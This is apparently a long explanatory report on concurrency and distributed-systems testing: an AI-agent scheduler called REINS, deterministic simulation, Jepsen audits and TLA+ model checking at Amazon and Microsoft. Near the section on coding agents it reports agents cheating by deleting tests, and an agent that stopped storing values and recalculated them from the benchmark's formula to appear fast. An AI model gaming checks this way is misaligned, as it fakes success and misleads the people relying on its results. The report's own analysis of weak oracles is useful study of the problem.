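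A plan sets the order of a few key steps and conditions on certain variables when those steps happen. The scheduler holds back any thread that is about to take a planned step too early and picks among the remaining threads at random. If the run gets stuck, the scheduler releases a held thread or drops the rest of the plan. The agent then learns how much of the plan took place and whether the program failed.

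One bug REINS found is in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of blocks of compiled code and a flag that records whether the list has anything in it. When the flag is off, the engine skips a check for out-of-bounds memory accesses.

1. The main thread removes the last block and notes that the list is empty, but has not yet turned the flag off.
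2. A worker thread adds a new block and turns the flag on.
3. The worker starts running code that accesses memory.
4. The main thread, relying on its outdated count, turns the flag off.
5. The worker makes an out-of-bounds access. The engine skips the check, and the program crashes.

The agent's first plan required only that the worker turn the flag on before the main thread turned it off. The runs followed the plan, but nothing crashed. The agent worked out that the worker was adding another block, which turned the flag back on, before its next memory access. The second plan triggered the crash by requiring the worker to be accessing memory when the main thread turned the flag off, and to make another access immediately afterwards.

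Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with five other search methods on RaceBench and 52 other programs. RaceBench has 15 programs, each in five variants, with 20 artificial bugs per variant. The 52 other programs are mostly small and have one bug each. Every method had five hours per target.

| Method | RaceBench bugs found (of 1,500) | Other programs (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 769 | 48 |
| SURW | 731 | 46 |
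| RFF | 645 | 47 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 489 | 43 |
| Random walk | 439 | 35 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 413 | 44 |

SURW randomly picks an order for selected events, with each possible order equally likely. RFF tracks which write each read gets its value from and favours combinations it has seen less often. Neither uses an AI model.

REINS has only a small lead over SURW. On RaceBench, REINS found more bugs in seven of the 15 programs, SURW found more in another seven, and they tied on one. Zhang and colleagues ran each method only once, so another run could change which one leads. The comparison between REINS and a random walk is more convincing, because they used the same scheduler and REINS found 75% more bugs.

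REINS needs few runs but a lot of reasoning time. On the 52 programs, every bug it found took about 100 controlled runs or fewer, while other methods sometimes needed thousands. But REINS took a median of about seven minutes, making it 100 to 1,000 times slower than the others. On RaceBench, the agent read between 5.7 million and 153 million tokens (fragments of text) per target, although about 90% of these were cheaper repeats of earlier input. It would make sense to run a random search first and keep the agent for the bugs it misses. In the five variants of one video encoder, REINS found all 30 of the bugs the random walk had found and 38 more.

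The procedure the AI model followed also affected how many bugs it found. A general agent with the same model and scheduler but no set procedure found 46 bugs in the video encoder, while REINS found 68. REINS's total fell to 41 without the step that records how threads actually use shared variables.

REINS also found six previously unknown bugs in Mozilla software, using existing tests. Three are in SpiderMonkey, and the developers confirmed and fixed them. The other three, including a deadlock over two locks, are in NSPR, a library that provides threads and locks. Mozilla had not confirmed those three when the paper came out. The study didn't test REINS on code known to be AI-written.

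For oversight, the best feature of REINS is that anyone can check its bug reports without trusting the agent. Only 17.6% of the suspicions that the agent tested in the video encoder led to a bug, but when one does, the result is a crash that anyone can replay. A run that finds no bugs is much weaker evidence, because the agent decides where to look and can dismiss a suspicion after reading the code, and there is no equivalent of the PCT bound for the probability that it missed something.

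### Beyond the scheduler's reach

A scheduler can only reorder steps that the test makes the program take. On RaceBench, the best method found only 51% of the bugs, partly because every method used a single input per program and some bugs need a different one. This is a serious problem when an agent writes the tests. In the ConCovUp study, Claude Code's tests missed most of the pairs of conflicting accesses, and no schedule can expose a bug in a pair that the tests miss.

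A test also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether a run went wrong. Crashes, deadlocks and failed assertions are easy to detect, but a wrong account balance goes unnoticed unless the test checks the balance. REINS doesn't look for such silent errors. Fray caught the four-year-old Kafka bug because the developers had written an assertion that a closed stream must never go back to closing. Without that assertion, the same schedule might well have counted as a pass.

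Many of these tools also do not fully model how compilers and processors can reorder memory operations. Because of this reordering, one thread may see another's writes in a different order from the source code. For example, thread A stores a result and then sets a "ready" flag, but thread B sees the flag set and still reads the old result. This is called *weak memory* behaviour, and no interleaving of the steps as written can produce it. Double-checked locking without `volatile` can fail in Java for this reason.

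Fray's guarantee that its search space includes every concurrency bug holds only for programs without data races. In benchmark tests, Fray missed seven of 53 known bugs, six of which were data races. Li and colleagues advise running a dedicated data-race detector first. Loom models weak memory, but only partly follows the rules of the C11 standard for the C language. According to its README, Loom leaves out some executions that the standard allows, so it can miss bugs. It also treats the strictest kind of memory access as a weaker one, which can cause false alarms.

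Runs can differ even under the same thread schedule. Fray records and replays clock readings but not file operations or Java's standard random numbers, so a program whose behaviour depends on those may not fail the same way twice. Fray also controls only the threads of a single program, whereas the DynamoDB failure arose between separate Enactors. Reproducing that kind of bug on demand requires simulating the machines and the network as well.

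## What do simulation and fault injection find in distributed systems?

*Deterministic simulation testing* runs a whole distributed system inside one program that also simulates the network, disks, clock and failures, so engineers can repeat any run exactly. *Fault injection* means deliberately causing crashes, delays, lost messages or disk errors, in a simulation or on real machines. Fault injection has exposed lost data in several databases, and simulation has taken seconds to reproduce bugs that engineers could hardly reproduce by hand. Most of the evidence comes from code that people wrote, or from systems whose makers don't say who wrote the code. The exception is ParticleDB, a database built with AI help.

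### One seed for the whole run

1. The tester picks a number, called the *seed*, which starts a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random but is always the same for the same seed, and every random choice in the run comes from it.
2. The simulated machines take turns inside one program, and the simulator decides whose turn it is. Time is just a counter. When every machine is waiting, the simulator moves the counter to the next event, so a 30-second timeout passes almost instantly.
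3. When one machine sends a message to another, the simulator puts it in a queue. It may deliver the message promptly, late, twice or never.
4. The simulator injects faults, such as crashing a machine or damaging part of a disk.
5. Simulated clients send requests throughout, and the simulator checks that the required properties hold.
6. If a check fails, the tool reports the seed. Running the same version of the code with that seed repeats the failure event by event.

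The database FoundationDB is the best-known early example. Its developers test every new feature this way, according to Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *FoundationDB*. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports that the simulator covers about ten seconds of the system's time in each second it runs. One test arranges records in a ring and has clients rearrange them in ways that should keep the ring whole, so a transaction that takes effect only partly can break it. *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, notes on a talk about the simulator, includes a configuration for this test in which clients attempt 1,000 transactions a second while the simulator kills machines, cuts off parts of the network one after another and reconnects them in reverse order.

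### A crash between two writes

Suppose a server keeps two bank accounts, A and B, with 100 in each. Transfers between them should leave the total at 200. To move 30 from A to B, the server writes A's new balance to disk and then B's. With one seed, the run goes as follows.

| Simulated time | Event | A on disk | B on disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | A client asks to move 30 from A to B | 100 | 100 | 200 |
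| 13 ms | The server writes A's new balance | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| 13.5 ms | The simulator crashes the server | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| 900 ms | The server restarts and reads both balances | 70 | 100 | 170 |

After the restart, the check finds a total of 170 and reports the seed. The total on disk also falls briefly to 170 in a run without a crash, which is harmless if no client can see it. The check therefore has to examine what clients can read, rather than the disk at every instant.

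An ordinary test of transfers would pass. Suppose that in production the gap between the writes lasts 1 millisecond, and the server makes one transfer a second and crashes once a month. Each crash then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the gap, so the bug would appear on average once in 83 years on one server, or once a month across 1,000 servers. A simulator can crash the server at a random moment in every run, which gives 3,000 runs a 95% chance of exposing the bug. At FoundationDB's speed, those runs would take 50 minutes if each simulated ten seconds.

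The usual fix is a log. The server first writes one record, "A = 70, B = 130", waits for it to reach the disk, and only then changes the accounts. After a crash, it applies the record again. Because the record holds the new balances rather than "subtract 30", applying it twice leaves the same balances as applying it once.

Rerunning the failing seed is not enough to confirm the fix, because the new code takes different steps and the same random numbers may now crash the server at a harmless point. A team also needs to run thousands of new seeds and, preferably, a test that always crashes the server at the dangerous point. FoundationDB's developers mark such points in the code so that the simulator can trigger failures there.

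A simulation of the Planner and two Enactors should also be able to expose the DynamoDB failure, if someone had thought to check that the clean-up never deletes the live plan, or at least that the name still has addresses.

### Why random faults work at all

A network of 100 machines can split into two groups in about 6 × 10^29 ways, so no test can try them all. *common safety pitfalls found by jepsen* cites Majumdar and Niksic, who showed that a small random set of failure scenarios can meet a specific coverage goal.

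Suppose a test should place every pair of machines on opposite sides of a network split at least once. If a coin flip assigns each machine to a side, a given pair is separated half the time, so the chance that 20 random splits all fail to separate it is 1/2^20. With 100 machines there are 4,950 pairs, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 4,950/2^20, or about 0.5%. Twenty splits are nearly always enough. Finding a bug that appears only if the split also comes at a particular moment takes many more runs.

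### Where to put the simulator

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, keeps a copy of its data on each of several machines, called replicas. Its built-in simulator runs the real code for storage and for agreement between replicas, but replaces the disks and network with versions it controls, according to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026). The developers made this possible by avoiding threads in the code that controls the database.

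A simulator built into a system can check for problems that clients would not notice. Whenever two replicas commit the same request, TigerBeetle's simulator compares their checksums, which are short codes computed from the data. It also checks that a replica with an undamaged log can restart without help from the others. If replicas requested help unnecessarily, clients might notice nothing until a power cut restarted every replica at once and each one waited for the others.

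Antithesis, a company founded in 2018, puts the simulation underneath the software instead. Its product is a *deterministic hypervisor*, a program that runs virtual machines and controls everything in them that could vary between runs. The hypervisor simulates the hardware, network and time for an entire set of programs, according to SE Radio's summary of an interview with Will Wilson, the company's chief executive and a former FoundationDB engineer. Customers do not need to redesign their software, but they do need simulated stand-ins for outside services such as payment providers. According to the same summary, Antithesis found several serious bugs before a major upgrade of the Ethereum blockchain in 2022, though this is the company's own account.

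The third approach injects faults into a running cluster. Jepsen, an open-source test library from Kyle Kingsbury's consultancy of the same name, runs the real programs on real machines, cuts network connections, kills processes and records the responses clients receive. Chaos testing, also called chaos engineering, often injects faults into a system that is serving customers, which limits how much damage engineers can risk.

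| Design | What it can replay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator built into the system (FoundationDB, TigerBeetle) | The whole run, from its seed | The real operating system, disks and network, and any code that runs outside the simulator |
| Deterministic hypervisor (Antithesis) | The whole run, including unmodified programs | The real hardware, and outside services |
| Faults in a live cluster (Jepsen, chaos testing) | The requests and faults, but not their exact timing | Most internal state, and any interleaving that doesn't happen to occur |

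Assertions inside a database still work when Jepsen or Antithesis tests it, so TigerBeetle overstates its case when it argues that these tools test a database only from the outside. But comparing the internal state of all the replicas at every commit does require a purpose-built test.

Teams can also combine the designs. In December 2025, Jepsen added support for running its tests inside Antithesis (Jepsen, 2026). Test runs can be replayed exactly there, but not on a real cluster.

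### How to tell that a run was wrong

The bank example has an easy oracle because the total never changes. But the right answer often depends on the order in which the database handled overlapping requests, which the tester doesn't know. *Linearizability checking* deals with this by recording when each operation started and ended and what it returned. The recorded history is linearizable if the operations can be put in a single order that meets two conditions.

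- If one operation ended before another started, it comes first in the order.
- Carrying out the operations one at a time in that order would give the recorded results.

Here is a history for a single stored value that starts at 0.

| Client | Operation | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes 1 | 0 ms | 10 ms |
| 2 | reads, gets 1 | 2 ms | 4 ms |
| 3 | reads, gets 0 | 5 ms | 7 ms |

Client 2 read 1, so its read must come after the write. Client 3 read 0, so its read must come before the write, and therefore before client 2's read. But client 3's read began after client 2's had ended, so no legal order exists and the database has returned stale data. If client 3 had started at 3 ms, the two reads would have overlapped and there would be a legal order: client 3's read, the write, then client 2's read.

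Searching for an order can be slow because ten operations that all overlap can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A request that timed out may or may not have taken effect, so the checker also has to allow for both.

In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) avoided most of this search because TigerBeetle stamps each request with a time that fixes its place in the order. The database is meant to provide *strong serializability*, which extends the same requirement to transactions that touch several records. Kingsbury first used Elle, Jepsen's checker, to confirm that the timestamps agreed with the order in which requests started and ended. A second program then went through the requests in timestamp order and compared every answer with the one given by a model of the database. The model handles one request at a time, so it has no concurrency bugs, but it still took more than 1,600 lines of code.

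Checkers can also be wrong. In October 2026, Jepsen fixed what it called a major safety bug in one of Elle's tests. The bug came from faults in Bifurcan, a library that Kingsbury had described in the TigerBeetle report as thoroughly tested.

### Bugs that a good simulator missed

Kingsbury's TigerBeetle report is a rare independent check on a system whose developers had already simulated it extensively, although TigerBeetle paid for the work. From version 0.16.26 on, Kingsbury found no violation of strong serializability under crashes, network cuts, clock errors, disk corruption or upgrades. Across all the versions, however, there were seven crashes and two safety bugs. One safety bug was minor and affected only a debugging feature. The other made queries leave out results, even on a healthy cluster, and one query returned a single transfer instead of nine.

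The query was for transfers that matched on two fields. TigerBeetle keeps a sorted list for each field and scans both lists together. When the scan of one list gets ahead, the other jumps forward to catch up. After some jumps, the code wrongly treated a list as finished. Four of TigerBeetle's fuzzers, which test software with random inputs, ran queries, but all four missed the bug.

TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why four fuzzers missed the bug. Two of them never combined lists. The other two, including the main simulator, created transfers in a regular pattern that made the expected number of results easy to calculate. The pattern also kept the lists in step, so no jumps were needed. Once the developers switched to random transfers and a detailed model of the correct results, the fuzzer found the bug easily.

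The simulator also missed a bug because it damaged whole disk sectors, which TigerBeetle's checksums detected and its repair process fixed. Kingsbury found the bug by flipping single bits. If the bit was in the unused padding after the data, the checksum still matched, but the server crashed because the padding was no longer all zeros, even though the damage was harmless.

Running more seeds would not have exposed either bug, because the simulator could not produce the input or fault needed to trigger it. The number of simulated hours is therefore a poor measure of assurance.

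Three more crashes involved upgrades, which had little test coverage, and two were in the Java client, the library that applications use to talk to the database. Kingsbury also found that after one machine in a three-machine cluster died, requests that had taken 1 to 50 milliseconds took about 100 seconds. The database still gave correct answers, so a test that checks only for wrong answers would pass. TigerBeetle later added performance tests to its simulator.

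### Other databases under Jepsen

Jepsen tested NATS, a messaging system, in December 2025. By default, NATS told clients that their messages were safe, then waited up to two minutes before making sure the data was on disk. A single power failure combined with a network cut or a paused process could lose those messages. NATS's default behavior matches that of the log in the bank example without the step that waits for the disk.

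Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports a similar loss when machines crash in quick succession. The database also lost updates without any faults, the same error as in the shared counter. Kingsbury's *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2* (2026) reports that Conductor, a system for running multi-step jobs, could forget a job or mark it as completed without running its tasks. The developers have since released patches for these serious bugs.

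ParticleDB comes from the same company, Orkes, and Jepsen describes it as built "for and with AI". *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 issues, including crashes, deadlocks, lost data and deleted tables that reappeared in distorted form. Most needed only one server, one client and no faults. By the last version tested, all but ten appeared to be resolved. The database still lost committed writes in normal operation under its default setting, and its strictest setting allowed lost updates. Orkes, which paid for the research, says a later version fixes the rest.

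This is the closest thing to a measured result on AI-written code, but it is hard to interpret because "with AI" could mean that AI wrote nearly all of the code or only some of it. The 96 issues are also only those that one investigation found, and there is no comparable human-written system to compare them with. Most of the issues could occur without any faults, so the more basic problem was probably a lack of thorough ordinary testing. Kingsbury also could not look for bugs in how the servers coordinate, because the builds that Orkes supplied couldn't run on several machines.

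Such investigations are also slow. Jepsen works full time for one client at a time and charges by the week. That suits a database that thousands of companies will use, but it can't keep pace with agents that change code every day.

### Coding agents and simulators

In April 2026, Antithesis (2026) released tools that let coding agents test and correct their code in its simulator without human help, and that alert a developer if an agent can't fix an error. Antithesis says developers can then rely on AI-generated code, but it sells the product and its announcement contains no measurements. The bugs that TigerBeetle's simulator missed are another reason to doubt the claim.

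Antithesis also argues that agents need outside checks because they sometimes cheat, for example by deleting tests. An external simulator makes it harder to fake a run, but it offers less protection if the agent also decides what the simulated clients do and what counts as a failure.

Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's conference notes, describes how an agent exploited a weak oracle. Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley gave a talk about a project in which an agent had to write the fastest possible key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name. One version was six times faster than any before it. The benchmark generated its values with a formula, and that version had stopped storing them and recalculated each one on request.

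This database would have appeared to do very well in crash tests that used the same benchmark, because it stores no data that a crash could destroy. A test that wrote random values and checked reads against a separate model would have exposed the problem immediately. TigerBeetle made a similar change to its fuzzer.

Independent teams have built smaller simulators. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickstrom, 2025) describes about a week's work on one for Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp has to coordinate messages from the user, replies from an AI model and tools that may still be running. The simulator replaces these with controlled versions, adds delays and errors, and checks that Amp becomes idle and that its record of the conversation is intact.

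In one race condition, a user's message arrived during a tool call and split the results across messages incorrectly. A related bug, reported by a user, corrupted conversations so badly that the AI provider rejected any further requests. The simulator found most of the bugs within a second, and one took about a minute. Wickstrom does not say whether an AI wrote the faulty code or the simulator. There seem to be no published figures on how many bugs in AI-written code a simulator finds, or how many of those agents fix correctly.

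### What a simulator costs to build

To make an existing program deterministic, engineers have to find everything that could make two runs differ. In *A reusable deterministic simulation testing framework for the BEAM*, written for Erlang, eta identifies four sources: the scheduling of processes, clocks and timers, outside input and output, and random numbers without a fixed seed.

The work needed to simulate a system depends heavily on its language and design. In Erlang, letting only one process run at a time also fixes the order of messages, so the framework doesn't have to intercept them. Amp was fairly easy to simulate because its tests could replace the timers and all outside services. Polar Signals, which makes performance-monitoring tools, had to compile its database FrostDB to WebAssembly, a portable code format, and modify the internals of the Go language. Polar Signals' *Deterministic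 Simulation Testing in Rust* describes a later database the company designed for simulation from the start. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes a team that had always wanted simulation but still had to work out how to make it work with Tokio, the library that runs its concurrent tasks.

Coding agents have probably reduced the work needed to make a system run in simulation. Much of that work is repetitive, such as replacing every call to the system clock, which agents do well. A team starting a new system can also tell an agent to design it for simulation, which takes far less work than converting it later. But Wickstrom's week of work covered only one component of one product, and no published study seems to compare the effort of building a simulator with and without agents.

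Any team can easily check whether an agent's simulator is deterministic, without reading its code. FoundationDB's developers did this by running about 1% of their simulations twice with the same inputs and comparing the results. It is much harder to check whether the simulated disk fails the way real disks do. An agent may wrongly treat a write as safe once the operating system accepts it, in both the database and the simulator, and the tests will then pass with every seed. Testing on real machines, as Jepsen does, could reveal the mistake if the test cuts the power as well as killing the process.

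## What does model checking a specification show, and what have companies gained from it?

Model checking can start before there is code to run, unlike controlled scheduling and simulation. It works from a *specification*, a precise statement of how a system may behave and which properties it must have. A *model checker* searches the states that the design can reach, usually within set limits, for one that breaks a property. Engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have found serious design errors this way, some in designs that had already passed review and long testing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that people designed and coded.

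Leslie Lamport's TLA+ is the best-known specification language. A TLA+ specification uses basic logic and set theory to describe a system as a set of variables and the steps that change them. TLC is its standard model checker.

### A lock that expires

Suppose several programs, called clients, update the same file, and each must first take a lock from a server. If a client crashed while holding an ordinary lock, the others would wait forever. The server therefore grants a *lease*, a lock that expires after a set time. But a client might pause for longer than its lease and then continue updating the file as if it still held the lock.

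Here is the design in TLA+.

```
---- MODULE Lease ----
EXTENDS FiniteSets
CONSTANT Clients
VARIABLES holder, working

Init == holder = "none" /\ working = {}

Acquire(c) == /\ holder = "none"
              /\ c \notin working
              /\ holder' = c
              /\ working' = working \union {c}

Expire     == /\ holder /= "none"
              /\ holder' = "none"
              /\ UNCHANGED working

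Finish(c)  == /\ c \in working
              /\ working' = working \ {c}
              /\ holder' = IF holder = c THEN "none" ELSE holder

Next == Expire \/ \E c \in Clients : Acquire(c) \/ Finish(c)

OneWorker == Cardinality(working) <= 1
====
```

The variable `holder` records which client has the lease, according to the server. The variable `working` is the set of clients that have taken the lock and not yet finished with the file. `Init` gives the starting state, in which the lock is free and no client is working.

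The next three definitions are the *actions*, the steps that the system can take. In each one, the lines without a prime mark (') are conditions that must hold now, and the lines with one give a variable's next value. The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there is some". `Acquire` lets a client take a free lock. `Expire` ends the lease without notifying the client, so `working` stays the same. `Finish` lets a client stop work and return the lock if it still holds the lock. `OneWorker` is the invariant that at most one client works on the file at a time.

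The specification has no clock. A lease can expire at any moment, and a client can wait any length of time before its next step, so these few lines cover every lease length and every pause.

TLC needs a specific set of clients, here A and B. It searches *breadth-first*, finding every state one step from the start before any state two steps away.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lock free, nobody working |
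| 1 | A has the lock and is working; B has the lock and is working |
| 2 | Lock free, A still working; lock free, B still working |
| 3 | B has the lock, A and B both working |

The sixth state breaks the invariant. TLC stops there and prints the path that led to it: A takes the lock, A's lease expires, and B takes the lock. Because TLC searches breadth-first, this counterexample is normally one of the shortest possible.

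A longer lease doesn't help, because a client can always pause for longer. A common remedy is to number the leases and have the file's storage reject any write whose number is lower than one it has already recorded. Two clients can still be working at once, so the team has to replace `OneWorker` with the property it actually needs, that no update is lost. Suppose the file holds a counter, and each client reads it and writes back the value plus 1. If the storage records lease numbers only when clients write, an update can still be lost.

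1. A gets lease 1 and reads 0.
2. Lease 1 expires. B gets lease 2 and reads 0.
3. A writes 1. The storage accepts it, having seen no higher number.
4. B writes 1. The storage accepts this too, and the counter stands at 1 after two additions.

The storage must also record the lease number when a client reads, so that after B's read it refuses A's late write. TLC would quickly find the fault if the specification included the reads and writes, but a reviewer who knows that numbered leases are the standard remedy might well miss it.

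*Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) is an engineer's account of a similar problem in a 2017 project on the database behind Azure DNS, Microsoft's DNS service. The database ran on a primary machine and four secondaries. A secondary fell behind while it saved a snapshot of the data, so the engineer designed a lease that would let only one secondary take a snapshot at a time. The primary never takes snapshots, so the engineer added an optimisation in which a secondary that became primary while holding the lease would immediately pass it on.

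TLC found a 12-step counterexample with three machines. The second machine received the lease, became primary and passed the lease to the third. The second machine then crashed, restarted and replayed the old record that had given it the lease, so two machines were allowed to take a snapshot. Without the optimisation, TLC found no violation. The project took just under a month, including only a few days to write and test the code. The bug had little to do with the parts of the design that had worried the engineer.

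### What a clean result covers

A clean result means TLC found no violation with the chosen numbers of machines, messages and failures. It doesn't rule out violations in larger systems, and the Azure engineer noted that doing so would take a proof.

Model checking also covers only the events in the specification. If the lease example left out `Expire`, it would have only three reachable states, and TLC would report that `OneWorker` always holds. That result would be correct for a lock that never expires, but useless for the lock in the example, which does expire.

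The limits on size are necessary because of *state explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets larger. In the lease example with *n* clients, any group of clients can be working, and the lock is either free or held by a client in that group, so there are 2^*n* + *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) reachable states.

| Clients | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 112 |
| 10 | 6,144 |
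| 20 | 11,534,336 |
| 30 | 17,179,869,184 |

A model checker that explores a million states a second would need nearly five hours to check 30 clients and almost nine months to check 40. These times are for a system with two variables and no network. Adding ten messages, each either in transit or not, could multiply them by 1,024.

If the clients are interchangeable, TLC can treat "A is working" and "B is working" as the same state, which reduces the 112 states for five clients to 11. People writing specifications also leave out detail to reduce the number of states, and deciding what to leave out is one of the harder parts of the work.

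Engineers usually check small systems and assume that a design error will show up in one. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, Lamport calls exhaustive checks of small models "surprisingly effective". The bug studies support this assumption, since Yuan and colleagues needed no more than three machines to reproduce nearly all of the failures they studied.

Model checking a design at only a few cluster sizes can miss a bug that appears at another size. Suppose a design lets a machine become leader if at least half of the machines vote for it, when the rule should be more than half. A leader needs two votes in a cluster of three machines and three votes in a cluster of five, so neither cluster can elect two leaders at once, and both checks pass. With four machines, two votes are enough, and the cluster can elect two leaders. A team should therefore check several sizes, including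 unusual ones such as even numbers.

### Symbolic checking and P

Apalache is a *symbolic* model checker for TLA+. It writes a formula that is true only if some sequence of, say, ten steps leads from the start to a violation. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula, so Apalache doesn't have to list states one by one. This can work well when variables have huge ranges, because the solver doesn't have to try each value. But a ten-step search would have missed the Azure DNS bug. The running time of symbolic checkers is also hard to predict. According to *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), a small change to a formula can turn a check that takes less than a second into one that never finishes in time.

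P is a language for describing a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. In P, the lease example would have one machine for the lock server and one for each client, with messages to request, grant and return the lock. This style is closer to how programmers already think about cloud services. AWS has developed P since 2019, and its teams have used it on designs for storage, databases and computing services.

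### Amazon: ten systems, then a change of language

AWS engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) reports that seven teams had used it on a total of ten large systems, and gives details for six components.

| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
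| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs, needing up to 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure without locks | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

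The total is ten bugs in about 3,000 lines of specification, excluding those in later fixes and optimisations. TLC missed the liveness bug because nobody had configured it to check liveness.

The DynamoDB case is the most persuasive because model checking found a bug that earlier testing and proofs had missed. Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication system, had tested the code with simulated message loss and reordering, run long stress tests and written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several early bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker TLC, running on ten servers, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest version had 35 steps.

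In another case, a bug survived several reviews and came to light only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning it and writing a specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The engineer already knew about the bug, which must have helped in deciding what to specify. But TLC also showed that the team's fix, which they had already reviewed, still failed in a different order of events.

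The engineers report that they also made changes they would otherwise have thought too risky, such as removing locks or relaxing the order of messages. With a precise specification, they could try an idea and use TLC to search for a way to break it.

Ten years later, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes similar benefits. Specifying the Aurora database's protocol for committing transactions across machines revealed a way to reduce each commit from two network round trips to one and a half. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always reflects the latest completed write. P helped the team remove several design bugs early, but the article doesn't say how many, or how long the work took.

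The two articles differ on how hard TLA+ is to learn. Newcombe and colleagues say engineers at every level got useful results within two to three weeks. Brooker and Desai say many engineers struggled to learn it once use spread beyond the first teams, which is partly why AWS turned to P. The first users had mostly chosen to learn TLA+, some in their own time, so two to three weeks is probably optimistic for an ordinary team.

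Both articles also describe a kind of failure that these specifications handle badly. A short slowdown can make clients retry, and the retries can keep the system overloaded long after the original cause is gone. Every step follows the design, so there may be no broken invariant for TLC to find. The long second stage of the 2025 DynamoDB outage looks like this kind of failure. The outage began with a race condition in the DNS software. TLC could have found it, but the TLA+ specification described in a 2022 Amazon paper, which *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* quotes, is of DynamoDB's core replication protocol.

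### Microsoft: what a database promises

Cosmos DB, Microsoft's distributed database, keeps copies of data in several regions and offers five *consistency levels*, which set how far a read may lag behind the latest write. Its engineers used TLA+ to design a feature that lets the database accept writes in several regions. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes their account of finding a critical safety bug while writing the specification, before they had written any code.

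In *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022) specified only what users could observe, not how the database works inside. The specification has 390 lines and took two person-months. They checked 14 safety and 10 liveness properties, covering every case with up to six writes in the log and sampling longer runs at random.

The work exposed an error in Microsoft's public documentation, which said that clients using the "consistent prefix" consistency level would never see writes out of order. But suppose a value has five copies, and a client writes A to copies 1, 2 and 3 and then B to copies 1, 4 and 5. A read from copy 5 returns B, and the next read, from copy 2, returns A. For single reads and writes, consistent prefix guaranteed no more than the weakest level, and Microsoft rewrote the description.

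Hackett and colleagues also argued that 12 statements about regions were redundant. Microsoft agreed for single reads and writes but kept the statements because the two levels differ for transactions, which the specification had left out. Microsoft's *Consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB* now refers users to TLA+ specifications for exact definitions.

The same specification helped explain a 28-day outage in another Azure service. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2023) describes a dispatcher that saved each task's details in Cosmos DB and queued the task's ID for a worker program. TLC produced this sequence.

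1. The dispatcher starts to save the details.
2. Most copies of the database receive them.
3. The dispatcher sees that the write has succeeded and puts the ID in the queue.
4. The worker takes the ID, reads from a copy that has not yet received the details and finds nothing.

The database was working as designed. At the consistency level the service used, one program is sure to see another's writes only if the two share a session token, a short record of how recent their view of the data is, and these two programs did not share one. A performance improvement had shortened the delay between the write and the read, which exposed the mistake. The team that handled the outage had undone the improvement and started a redesign that would take years. When Hackett and colleagues changed the model to send the token with the task ID, the counterexample disappeared.

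The modelling took about one person-day, but only because a specification of Cosmos DB already existed. The modellers also knew what had gone wrong and therefore which parts to include. The owner of the incident report had already suspected the cause and was mainly impressed by how clearly the model demonstrated it. The case shows that a specification can explain a failure with little work, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have thought to model that interaction in advance.

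### Why few teams do it

Little has been published about what companies gain from model checking specifications. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Lerena and colleagues, 2024) covers accounts of industrial use from 2013 to 2023. The search returned 261 different papers, of which only 37 met the basic criteria and 16 gave enough detail to analyse. All 16 report benefits, but Bögli and colleagues warn that teams rarely publish papers about abandoning TLA+, so the sample probably favours successes.

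Companies keep much of this work private, so 16 papers understate how widely they use TLA+. *TLA+ at AWS* mentions more than 100 models inside Amazon, and Lamport's collection describes hundreds at Oracle. Even so, most of the well-documented users are large cloud companies that can afford specialists and that lose a lot of money when a core service fails.

The main drawbacks are the time needed for training and upkeep. TLA+ looks more like mathematics than a programming language, and specifying an existing system can take weeks. The specification must then be updated whenever the design changes, or it will eventually stop matching the system. Amazon makes these updates for DynamoDB's replication protocol. Only 3 of the 16 papers discuss ways to keep a specification and its code consistent automatically.

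Programmers can also write faulty code from a correct design. Newcombe and colleagues say they do not know whether Amazon's code matches its specifications. The Azure engineer found that a checked specification made the code easy to write, but a programmer can still leave out a condition. Raft, a widely used protocol that lets several machines agree on a shared log, has a published TLA+ specification, yet Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement the protocol. The specification omits some things a real system needs, such as replacing a failed machine. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute.

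### Does someone have to write it?

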